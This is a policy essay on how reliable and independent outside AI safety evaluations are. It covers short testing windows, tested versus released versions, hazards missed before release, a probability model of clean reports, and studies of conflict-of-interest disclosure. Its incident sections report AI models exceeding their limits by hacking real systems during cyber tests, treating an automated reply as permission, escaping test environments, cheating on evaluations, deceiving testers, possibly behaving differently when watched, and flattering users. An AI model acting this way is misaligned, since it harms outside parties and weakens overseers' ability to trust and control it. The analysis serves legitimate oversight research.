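This study is especially relevant because patent examination starts from a presumption in favour of granting. Similarly, a developer that plans to release a model will normally go ahead unless someone finds a reason not to. In both cases, the applicant or developer gets what it wanted if the examiner runs out of time. The main difference is that patent examiners work for the government and applicants cannot choose them. Commissioned evaluations could do worse than patent examinations if commissioners' influence adds to the effect of haste, but the patent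 data cannot show whether it does.

### Auditors in the busy season

Financial audits are closer to commissioned evaluations, because the company being audited pays the auditor. Many American companies end their financial year in December, so their auditors have a busy season early the next year. In *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, López and Peters (2012) examined whether audit quality is lower during that season. They also measured workload compression, the extent to which an auditor's clients share the same year-end.

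López and Peters studied 8,384 yearly observations of companies from 2006 to 2009. Companies audited in the busy season had larger abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments beyond what a company's business would explain and can be a sign that managers are shaping reported profits. These companies were also more likely to meet or narrowly beat certain profit targets. Both patterns were stronger when the auditor's workload was more compressed.

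This is the weakest of the three bodies of evidence for a causal effect. Companies with December year-ends may be in different industries from other companies or have different incentives to report good profits, and abnormal accruals are only an indirect sign of a poor audit. The pattern is stronger among overloaded auditors, which supports a causal effect, but companies were not assigned to auditors at random.

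The study does point to time pressure that no single commissioner controls. If two developers release models in the same fortnight, a small evaluator may have to split its staff between them, even if each developer has allowed two weeks.

### How long AI evaluators have had

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

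The table below covers pre-release tests and longer work inside companies. The evaluation periods for GPT-4.5 and o3 come from METR, and those for the two Claude models come from Charnock and colleagues, whose later paper on embedded assessments describes METR's March pilot. The dates given for pre-release tests are the models' release dates.

| Date | Subject | Evaluator | Time | Version or material tested | Stated limits |
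|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | About a week | Earlier checkpoint, not the released model | Capability tests alone cannot manage the risk |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | Three weeks | Pre-release versions | Simple set-ups; more elicitation might raise scores |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside evaluators | One week | Pre-release access | Too short for much beyond obvious weaknesses, on Charnock and colleagues' general view |
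| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and AISI | A week or less | Pre-release access | Apollo was concerned that low deception rates might reflect awareness of being tested |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | About 22 hours of free conversation, plus question sets | Pre-release versions | No systematic attempt to get round safeguards |
| September 2026 | Astra | SecureBio | Four business days, cut from five | Pre-release access | Reduced scope |
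| March 2026 | Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents | METR | Three weeks, one person | Live internal systems | Only some of the monitoring systems |
| July and August 2026 | Agents in the Hugging Face attack | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site | Records; the main model was unavailable | Root causes excluded |
| August to October 2026 | AI's effect on Anthropic's research | METR | 11 weeks | Internal data and staff interviews | Low confidence about future obstacles |
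| From November 2026 | OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce | Six weeks planned | Test designs, transcripts and a few models | Other safety tests excluded |
| From November 2026 | Subversion by OpenAI's models | Apollo Research | Four months planned | Agreed models and periods | Four specific claims |

These examples are not a representative sample, since evaluators are more likely to mention a deadline when they are unhappy with it. The tasks also differ widely. Still, the longest periods were all for work inside a company, and SecureBio had less time with Astra in 2026 than METR had with o3 in 2025. The longer assessments have therefore not solved the problem of short evaluation periods for tests just before a release.

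Evaluators who spend longer inside a company may still have too little time for the question they are studying. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, criticize "razor-thin" deadlines for outside evaluators and think time limits also cast doubt on the findings of embedded evaluators. An evaluator with four months has plenty of time to test one claim about subversion, but not to learn how a large company works.

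### When the released model differs from the tested one

Giving evaluators an early version of a model allows them more time but can leave the released version untested. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to a fault that it had since fixed, and released a later version. The early test was useful because Anthropic could still change the model. But Apollo's results did not cover the released version, so readers had to rely largely on Anthropic's own tests to judge how well the fix had worked.

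A reassuring finding about an early version is riskier to rely on, because if later training introduces a fault, neither the evaluator nor the reader has any sign of it. Versions can also differ greatly, as the two versions of Llama 4 did. METR had the opposite problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it could test the final version but no earlier ones.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that a finding should apply only to the version and setting tested, and that evaluators should reassess a model after each update. This is the safest rule, although it would be expensive for developers that update their models often. A minor update could reasonably get a shorter check if someone other than the developer confirmed that it was minor.

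### The case for moving quickly

OpenAI responded to the April 2025 reports by saying that automated tests had made its evaluations faster, and that the checkpoints it tested were essentially the same as the models it released. Automation does speed up existing tests, because a computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, but it helps less when someone has to read and understand an unexpected result. The claim about checkpoints may well have been true, but outsiders would have needed access to both versions to check it.

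Developers can also point out that they test throughout training, so the last week before a release is only a small part of the total testing period. Their internal tests can catch problems much earlier than an outside evaluator could. But an outside evaluator adds little independent assurance about the months before that week unless it can see the checkpoints or test records from that time.

Delay also has drawbacks. Sick people wait while the FDA reviews a drug, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the agency's deadlines could do more good than harm overall. For AI, Charnock and colleagues note that a longer evaluation takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. They add that a model may change a lot during 20 business days, so an evaluator that starts early may test the wrong version. A developer could avoid this by freezing the model for a month, but that would also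 postpone any safety improvements.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, and AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, gives a similar figure. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluations of one to three weeks often reveal only obvious weaknesses, and their later paper recommends continuous assessment inside the company. No study seems to compare what AI evaluators find in five days with what they find in 20, so the 20-day figure is based on experience and judgement.

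An evaluator could divide its work between an earlier checkpoint and the final version, which would give much of the benefit of a longer period without delaying the release. It would spend several weeks on the checkpoint, fixing its tools, searching widely and following up odd results, and then repeat the most informative tests on the final version over a few days. This would catch known problems that had grown worse, but could miss a new one that arose between the two versions. The evaluator would therefore need to know what the developer had changed and have the right to ask for more time if the results differed.

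## Hazards left out of pre-deployment AI assessments

Several harms from AI systems that became public in 2025 and 2026 can now be compared with what outside assessments had covered before each one. An assessment can omit a hazard because the terms of reference excluded it, the evaluator lacked access or time, existing tests could not detect it, or nobody had thought of it. The reason matters for prevention, since giving evaluators more time does not help if their contract excludes the hazard.

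Reviewing only cases where harm occurred cannot show how often assessments miss hazards. Four misses could be four out of five serious hazards or four out of 400. The public often hears nothing when an evaluator catches a hazard and the developer fixes it. Evaluators may also have run unpublished tests, so the lack of a public result does not prove that nobody tested for the hazard.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

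On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

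OpenAI thought the sycophancy came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people often enjoy being agreed with. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had only their impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

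OpenAI used outside testers for frontier models and for risky new product features. It expected this update to be fairly subtle, and did not mention any outside assessment in its account. GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch in May 2024, so the outside assessments of the original model provided little information about the version people were using a year later.

Sycophancy was a known hazard that existing methods could test for. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally for some time, and its guidelines for models discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at Anthropic had published tests for it in 2023. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its launch process. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy tests and said that behaviour and personality problems could now block a launch.

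### Long conversations with distressed users

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They say ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day the parents sued, however, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

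Long conversations carry more risk even if the safeguards do not weaken. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful reply each time a distressed user writes to it. A test that reads one reply will almost never catch this, but over 500 replies the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If the safeguards also weaken, the chance is higher, and a test made up of short exchanges cannot show by how much.

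GPT-4o's system card, published in August 2024, describes more than 100 external testers whose topics included self-harm and the tendency to treat a model as a person. OpenAI noticed that some early users spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and wrote that the effects over longer periods needed study. METR and Apollo Research also assessed GPT-4o, but for autonomy and scheming. Apparently none of this outside work covered months of use by one vulnerable person.

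Lack of time may have contributed. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week before launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. Testers can imitate a long conversation even on a short deadline by giving the model a prepared transcript to continue, but writing realistic transcripts takes time and some clinical knowledge.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests on self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only from the whole conversation, and tests for users under 18 that cover emotional reliance. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, but warns that the under-18 tests use difficult cases and do not estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. It presents these tests as its own work. The outside assessments in the card include SecureBio's on biology, Irregular's on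 cyberattacks and the security company Gray Swan's on hidden instructions that hijack a model. OpenAI now tests for these hazards, but readers mostly have to rely on its own account.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to edit photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing.

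People had also foreseen that AI could be used to make intimate images without consent. In an April 2025 talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) listed such images among the flaws that outside testers could help find. That August, journalists reported that a "spicy" setting in Grok's video tool had produced topless videos of a celebrity although the user had not asked for nudity.

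An evaluator could easily have run a basic test by uploading a consenting adult's photograph and asking Grok to undress the person. Testing whether a model can produce indecent images of children is harder. In Britain, making such an image is a crime even for a tester, and the government did not propose letting authorised bodies check models for this ability until November 2025.

xAI does not appear to have published any outside assessment of the image-editing feature from before its release. An evaluator may have tested it privately, or tested Grok only for other hazards, or never received an invitation. It is also possible that xAI knew of the risk and accepted it, in which case a better assessment might have changed nothing.

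### Agents that reached outside systems during tests

Around the time of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, agents in other organisations' tests also reached real systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems because a configuration error had left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet.

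AISI then found a similar problem in its own work. It documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI said the actions took place in 10 of 122 runs and that some were directed at real people and organisations. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* reports that a private cybersecurity tester made a similar disclosure. Irregular, a contractor that runs cyber tests for several developers, was among the testers affected.

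In these cases the tests themselves exposed outsiders to harm. AISI meant its agents to attack only a simulated network, but it gave them live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that the instructions named the permitted networks and some forbidden systems, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed.

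Cyber tests usually measure whether a model can complete an attack, and the score does not show what else the model did along the way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at one set of long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. An evaluator would have to read the transcripts or log everything leaving the test environment to learn whether the model stayed within its limits.

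Evaluators already knew about most of the contributing factors. In March 2026 AISI published a test of whether agents could escape from sealed environments. In April it reported that an agent inside one had identified the organisation running it and a human operator. In June METR found that Sol cheated unusually often, and on 21 July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Even so, AISI described the behaviour in its incident as "possible, sustained, and new".

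Existing methods also work less well when many agents interact. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as they move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents. Testing one agent at a time could hardly have revealed the coordination behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Causes in each case

| Case | Excluded by scope | Limited access | Too little time | Beyond existing methods | Unforeseen |
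|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes: no sycophancy test at launch, and apparently no outside assessment | Cannot be established | No sign of it | No | No |
| Long conversations | Partly: self-harm covered, months of use apparently not | Cannot be established | Possible | Partly | No |
| Grok images | Cannot be established | Cannot be established | Cannot be established | No for adults; legal limits on tests involving children | No |
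| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Yes: outside tests rarely covered internal use | Yes | Cannot be established | Partly: many interacting agents | Partly |
| Other agents in cyber tests | Partly: scores measured ability more than conduct | Cannot be established for private tests | Cannot be established | Partly | Partly |

None of the hazards was completely unforeseen, which suggests that priorities and scope were a larger problem than a lack of imagination. But hindsight makes the omissions look worse than they were. By early 2025, people had named a great many AI hazards, most of which have not led to a public disaster, and an evaluator with a week could not have tested them all.

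The evidence is also uneven. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o failure in unusual detail, so that row of the table is fairly complete, but the Grok row is mostly blank because xAI published so little. A developer that explains its mistakes gives critics more evidence, so a count of known failures would make the more open company look worse.

### Internal use before release

Apollo Research criticised the usual focus on the finished model, which leaves out how a developer's own staff and agents use the model before release. Charnock and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had reached models through an interface and had no access to the developer's live internal systems.

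Developers increasingly use their most capable models for AI research and safety-critical work. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent evaluators had not seriously examined developers' monitoring and containment before weaknesses in those controls let agents evade oversight and reach outside systems. They want these evaluators to examine at least how developers monitor internal agents, what limits they place on those agents, and whether the models are aligned.

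OpenAI has since changed its procedures. According to its system card for Astra, the company requires models of that class to pass alignment tests before internal use, restricts their use for an initial period, and monitors all their tool use. In effect, it treats internal use as a form of deployment. By late 2026, outside evaluators had only begun to check such controls, through the METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research projects described earlier.

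### Social harms

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on social harms. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. The paper scores how much detail each gave, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand and interpret the result), on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

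Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned labour conditions. Third parties hardly covered the subject either, because developers hold the evidence. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

Part of the gap between 0.77 and 2.64 comes from how Reuel and colleagues selected their sources. They searched for third-party papers on each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, which are probably more detailed than a release report that covers a whole model. They scored how much the reports disclosed but did not judge the quality of the tests. The paper discloses that some of the researchers had also worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

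The study provides less evidence about assessments carried out with a developer's cooperation. Reuel and colleagues reviewed reports from AISI, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. This is some evidence of what those evaluators have focused on, but not a count of the subjects they covered. The study's seven subjects also don't include sycophancy or emotional reliance, so they fit the cases above poorly.

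Ten interviews with people at AI developers help explain the pattern. One interviewee said developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or are required by regulation. This person also said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another thought companies kept quiet about the environment to avoid looking bad. Others pointed to a lack of staff and good tests. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are.

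Governments have encouraged the focus on severe risks. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents two years of testing in areas including cyber security, chemistry and biology. Kalkar and colleagues show that American lawmakers have made similar choices. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from 2028, and a federal bill would require checks every six months on whether developers are mitigating such risks.

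AISI's publications include studies of social harms such as sycophancy, political misinformation, persuasion and AI-generated images of child abuse. Most of these appear to be general research rather than checks on whether a particular model was ready for release.

### The case for concentrating on catastrophic risks

An evaluator with only days to test a model may reasonably spend them on harms that nobody could reverse, such as those from a pathogen made with the model's help. Developers can fix some other problems soon after release. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the chatbot flatter users within days. Tests of biological and cyber abilities also need rare expertise and, often, versions of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

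Many social harms are easier to study after release. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot for bias, and the third-party papers that Reuel and colleagues collected show that researchers do such testing. The danger may also depend on how the model is used. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model might screen job applicants or draft emails, and that perhaps only the first use needs an independent evaluation. Assessing the model on its own before release would be a poor way to detect unfair hiring.

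This argument works better for biased hiring than for the harms described above. Withdrawing an update does not undo a decision that a user made on its advice, and an image that has spread online, like a pathogen, cannot be recalled. Even a rare harm can affect many people, since a behaviour that harms one in 10,000 of 500 million weekly users harms 50,000. Most of the evidence about long conversations is also in the developer's logs, which outside researchers cannot see.

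Outsiders who find problems after release may lack a safe, agreed way to report them. Longpre said that people who find ordinary security flaws in software often have legal protection, an agreed way to report them and the chance of a reward. He said that people who found most other kinds of flaws in AI systems had none of these in April 2025, although some developers had started to build reporting systems. Those people tended to keep quiet, email one company or post about the flaw on social media.

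Clinicians would be better judges of a conversation with a suicidal teenager than biologists who test for weapons, and a developer could commission them without taking time from the biologists. A developer that cites limited capacity therefore explains why one evaluator has a narrow scope, but not why it commissioned no one else to cover the missing subject.

### Problems that outside evaluators found

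Outside evaluators have caught serious problems before or around release, as Apollo Research did with an early version of Claude Opus 4 and METR did with Sol. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says that AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and that the institute works with developers to fix such weaknesses before wide use. Between generations of models, the time testers needed to find a general way past a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold improvement. The source is a government praising its own institute, but its claim that every system remained vulnerable does not favour the developers.

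AISI has continued to test models after release. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the result does not show that the models could defeat a capable security team. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models an easier starting point than AISI intended.

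GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. An evaluator with four days could run several copies at once but would have time for only about two rounds, leaving little chance to fix a set-up mistake and start again.

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026 illustrates what a separate assessment can add. AISI gave the model a security task in a simulated environment and recorded whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, Help Net Security reports. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify the limits. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval.

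One of OpenAI's own comparisons had instead favoured Astra. The company simulated 54,218 coding tasks based on its staff's work and counted signs of more serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the totals as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both results can be true, because a model might behave better in routine programming and worse in a security test that offers it targets to attack. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's comparison would have thought Astra was generally the safer model. OpenAI did, however, describe AISI's findings in the system card it published at launch.

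AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, and it warned that Astra might have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It still thought the model could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside one. AISI said information from earlier incidents had proved valuable for this kind of assessment. Such information helps evaluators find known failures in new models, but AISI called detecting failures that no previous model had shown "an urgent and open technical question".

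## How much a clean report should reassure

A clean report should reassure a reader only to the extent that the evaluator would have reported the hazard if it existed. For that to happen, the terms of reference must include the hazard, the evaluator must have enough access to test for it adequately, the test must detect it in the time allowed, and the finding must survive into the published text. The chance of all four is a product:

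chance of being reported = in scope × adequately tested × detected × published

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. The last factor is therefore the chance that a serious finding survives review. This may be much lower than the share of the evaluator's text that survives, because a commissioner could leave 99% of a report unchanged and delete only the sentence that states the finding.

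As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a reader has not seen the terms of reference and thinks there is a 50% chance that they cover a certain hazard. The other three chances are 70%, 80% and 90%:

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.25

Now suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have the hazard, and that evaluators never raise false alarms. They report the hazard in about 50 of the 200 models. The other 150 get clean reports, and so do the 800 harmless models. A reader who sees a clean report should therefore lower the chance of the hazard from 20% to 150/950, or about 16%. In general, if h is the chance of the hazard before the report and r is the chance of its being reported, the chance after a clean report is

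h(1 − r) / (1 − hr)

If the reader learns that the hazard was in scope, r rises to about 0.5 and the chance falls to 11%. If the hazard was out of scope, r is zero and the chance stays at 20%, however good the rest of the work was. Perfect testing, detection and publication would also lower the chance only to 11% if the reader still saw a 50% chance that the hazard was out of scope. So in this example, learning that the terms covered the hazard lowers the chance about as much as removing every other weakness would.

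False alarms would make a clean report slightly less reassuring, because fewer harmless models would get one. If evaluators wrongly reported the hazard in 10% of harmless models, the 16% would become 17%. The example also assumes that a commissioner who dislikes a finding removes it and publishes the rest, rather than blocking the whole report.

Nobody seems to have measured these factors for AI evaluations, but evaluators' accounts sometimes show that one of them is low. SecureBio did not systematically test ways around GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the testing factor for that hazard was low. In the Hugging Face investigation, incomplete transcripts lowered the same factor until OpenAI supplied most of the missing material.

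### Why a second evaluator may add little

Suppose a second evaluator with the same chances of success also produces a clean report. If the two evaluators' terms of reference were drawn up independently, the chance that both would miss an existing hazard is about 0.75², or 0.56. The reader's estimate of the probability that a hazard exists then falls from 16% to 12.3%.

If both worked from the same terms, there is a 50% chance that neither was looking for the hazard. If the terms did cover it, each evaluator still had about a 50% chance of missing it:

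0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5² ≈ 0.62

The estimate then falls only to about 13.5%. The second report adds less because a hazard that the first evaluator did not report has about a 67% chance of lying outside the terms, where a second evaluator with the same terms cannot find it either.

The difference is small with two evaluators but grows as more join. Ten clean reports would bring the estimate down to 1.4% under independent terms but leave it at 11% under shared terms, where no number of further reports could lower it much.

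A commissioner that wants to reassure readers could instead ask the second evaluator to examine everything the first one's terms excluded. In the example, this brings the estimate to 11% with only two evaluators, which is better than independent terms because the scopes never overlap. But the two evaluators would have to cover everything between them, which OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026 are not designed to do.

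Evaluators who work under different terms can still miss the same hazard if they use the same public tests, examine the same early checkpoint, or rely on transcripts that the same employee selected. The calculation also assumes that the reader would have seen an adverse second report, which is false if the commissioner can obtain several reports and release only the one it prefers.

### How disclosure affects the person who discloses

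Readers seldom get enough information to attempt this calculation. More often, they get a statement that the evaluator has a conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy for dealing with such conflicts includes disclosure. Disclosure works only if readers know how much to discount what they read, and if the evaluator does not become more biased after disclosing.

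In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both conditions with 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and estimators learned of this conflict in only one of those two groups.

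The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results in full:

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advice by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict departed from the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who did not know, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance, and they made larger errors. They also tended to earn less, while their advisers tended to earn more, although neither difference in earnings was quite statistically significant.

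Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect the listener to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The jars were an imperfect test because students tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, even though individual estimates were further off. A follow-up with 261 people used house prices, which participants estimated more accurately, and paired each adviser with the same estimator for four rounds. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when it was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting.

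*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported further experiments, and Sunita Sah directly repeated the main one in 2019. Her advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed the conflict. But according to FORRT's replication record, she found little or no sign that disclosure led the people they advised to make higher or less accurate estimates. The effect on advisers is better established than the harm to the people they advise.

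Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three sets of these experiments. In the first, listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. In the second, listeners could punish bad advice. The third reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker object that the advisers in these studies were often telling identifiable lies, such as giving a number outside a range they knew contained the true value. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the researchers who studied punishment had also conceded that bad advice is much harder to identify in real life.

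This objection matters for AI evaluations because so many of their findings are judgements. An evaluator that calls weak evidence "adequate" can nearly always defend the word, so it has little to fear from exposure. Concern for reputation may not solve the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse.

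Disclosure seems to help when people can avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments, with real money at stake, in which disclosure helped in such cases. An AI evaluator that has to publish its fees might refuse them, as METR does. But it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so disclosing that dependence is less likely to change anything.

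### Whether readers discount enough

Doctors can heavily discount a study's findings when they notice who paid for it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The trials varied in rigour, and the summaries named a drug company as the funder, named the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding.

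Doctors discounted trials funded by drug companies, whether the trials were rigorous or weak. Compared with not mentioning funding, naming a company as the funder reduced by 37% the odds that doctors would rate a trial as more rigorous, and by 32% the odds that they would be more willing to prescribe the drug. Compared with naming the NIH, it reduced the odds for prescribing by 48%. If half of doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, that reduction means about a third would prescribe it after a company trial.

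The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that readers of a summary cannot see some important faults, such as withheld data or unpublished negative trials. Of the factors in the product above, rigour mainly improves testing and detection. A doctor who trusts the methods can therefore still reasonably doubt that the company would have published a bad result, although this may look unfair to a company that has run a good trial. The experiment cannot show whether the doctors discounted by the right amount.

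Two later experiments found no such reaction. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) asked 354 French general practitioners to rate their confidence in the conclusions of real company-funded trials from 0 to 10. Confidence was 0.4 points lower when the abstract disclosed the funder and the authors' conflicts of interest (95% confidence interval from 1.3 lower to 0.4 higher). The study was too small to detect a modest effect reliably, so it does not rule one out.

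In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists one summary each of a trial of an invented drug. Those who saw that a company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, compared with 4.76 among the others. Yet when asked directly, the psychiatrists strongly agreed that companies can influence results. They did rate trials that favoured the new drug 0.81 points less credible than trials that did not.

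The studies' designs may explain much of the disagreement. The American doctors knew that the trials were fictitious and that the study was about funding, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Each of them also read three summaries with different funding, so the contrast was easy to see. The French and Dutch doctors each read a single summary and did not know the study's purpose. Someone skimming a system card is probably in a similar position, and may know that conflicts matter without applying that knowledge to what they are reading.

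In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked academic economists and members of the American public how various conflicts would change their trust in a study. On average, a conflict reduced trust by 28%. They also estimated that a paper with a conflict was worth 39% less than an identical paper without one, measuring worth by how far a paper moves a reader's prior belief. Respondents knew the survey was about conflicts, and the researchers had to convert answers such as "somewhat" into percentages, so the ranking of conflicts is more informative than the exact figures.

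A company's right to review a study's results was among the most damaging conflicts. Trust fell by 52% when respondents learned that the company supplying the data had this right, and rose by 12% when the company had waived it. The size of a consulting fee mattered much less. A $10,000 fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. Respondents apparently worried more about control over the findings than about the size of the fee, which fits the evidence that selective publication explains much of the sponsorship effect in drug trials.

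Even a well-chosen discount is a crude way to judge a clean report, because it treats every hazard alike. In the worked example, a 39% discount would make the figure fall from 20% to about 17.4% instead of 16%. But a hazard that the terms excluded should stay at 20%, and one that the evaluator searched for thoroughly might deserve a much larger reduction. Readers can make those distinctions only if the report describes the evaluator's work as well as the conflict of interest.

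### What a report has to state

A reader needs six items to attempt the calculation. (The next section covers reporting standards that require some of them.)

| Item | What the evaluator should state | How it helps the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Hazards, parts of the system and uses left out, and who decided | Settles whether a particular hazard was in scope |
| Access | Model variants, tools, records and staff available, and requests that the commissioner refused | Shows whether the tests could have worked |
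| Version | The checkpoint and set-up tested, and any changes before release | Shows whether the findings apply to the product in use |
| Time | Working days, number of staff, attempts per test, and work dropped for lack of time | Helps to estimate the chance of detection |
| Redactions | Who could remove text or block the report, what they removed, and whether the conclusions depend on it | Helps to estimate the chance that a serious finding would have appeared |
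| Funding | Fees, free access, other business with the commissioner, and the prospect of more work | Suggests how far to doubt close judgements at every step |

Evaluators can also estimate some of the factors, for example by stating how likely their test runs were to reveal a behaviour that occurs at a given rate. Such a figure covers only the behaviour and conditions tested, but it is much more useful than saying they "found no evidence" of a problem.

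## Rules and funding arrangements meant to protect independence

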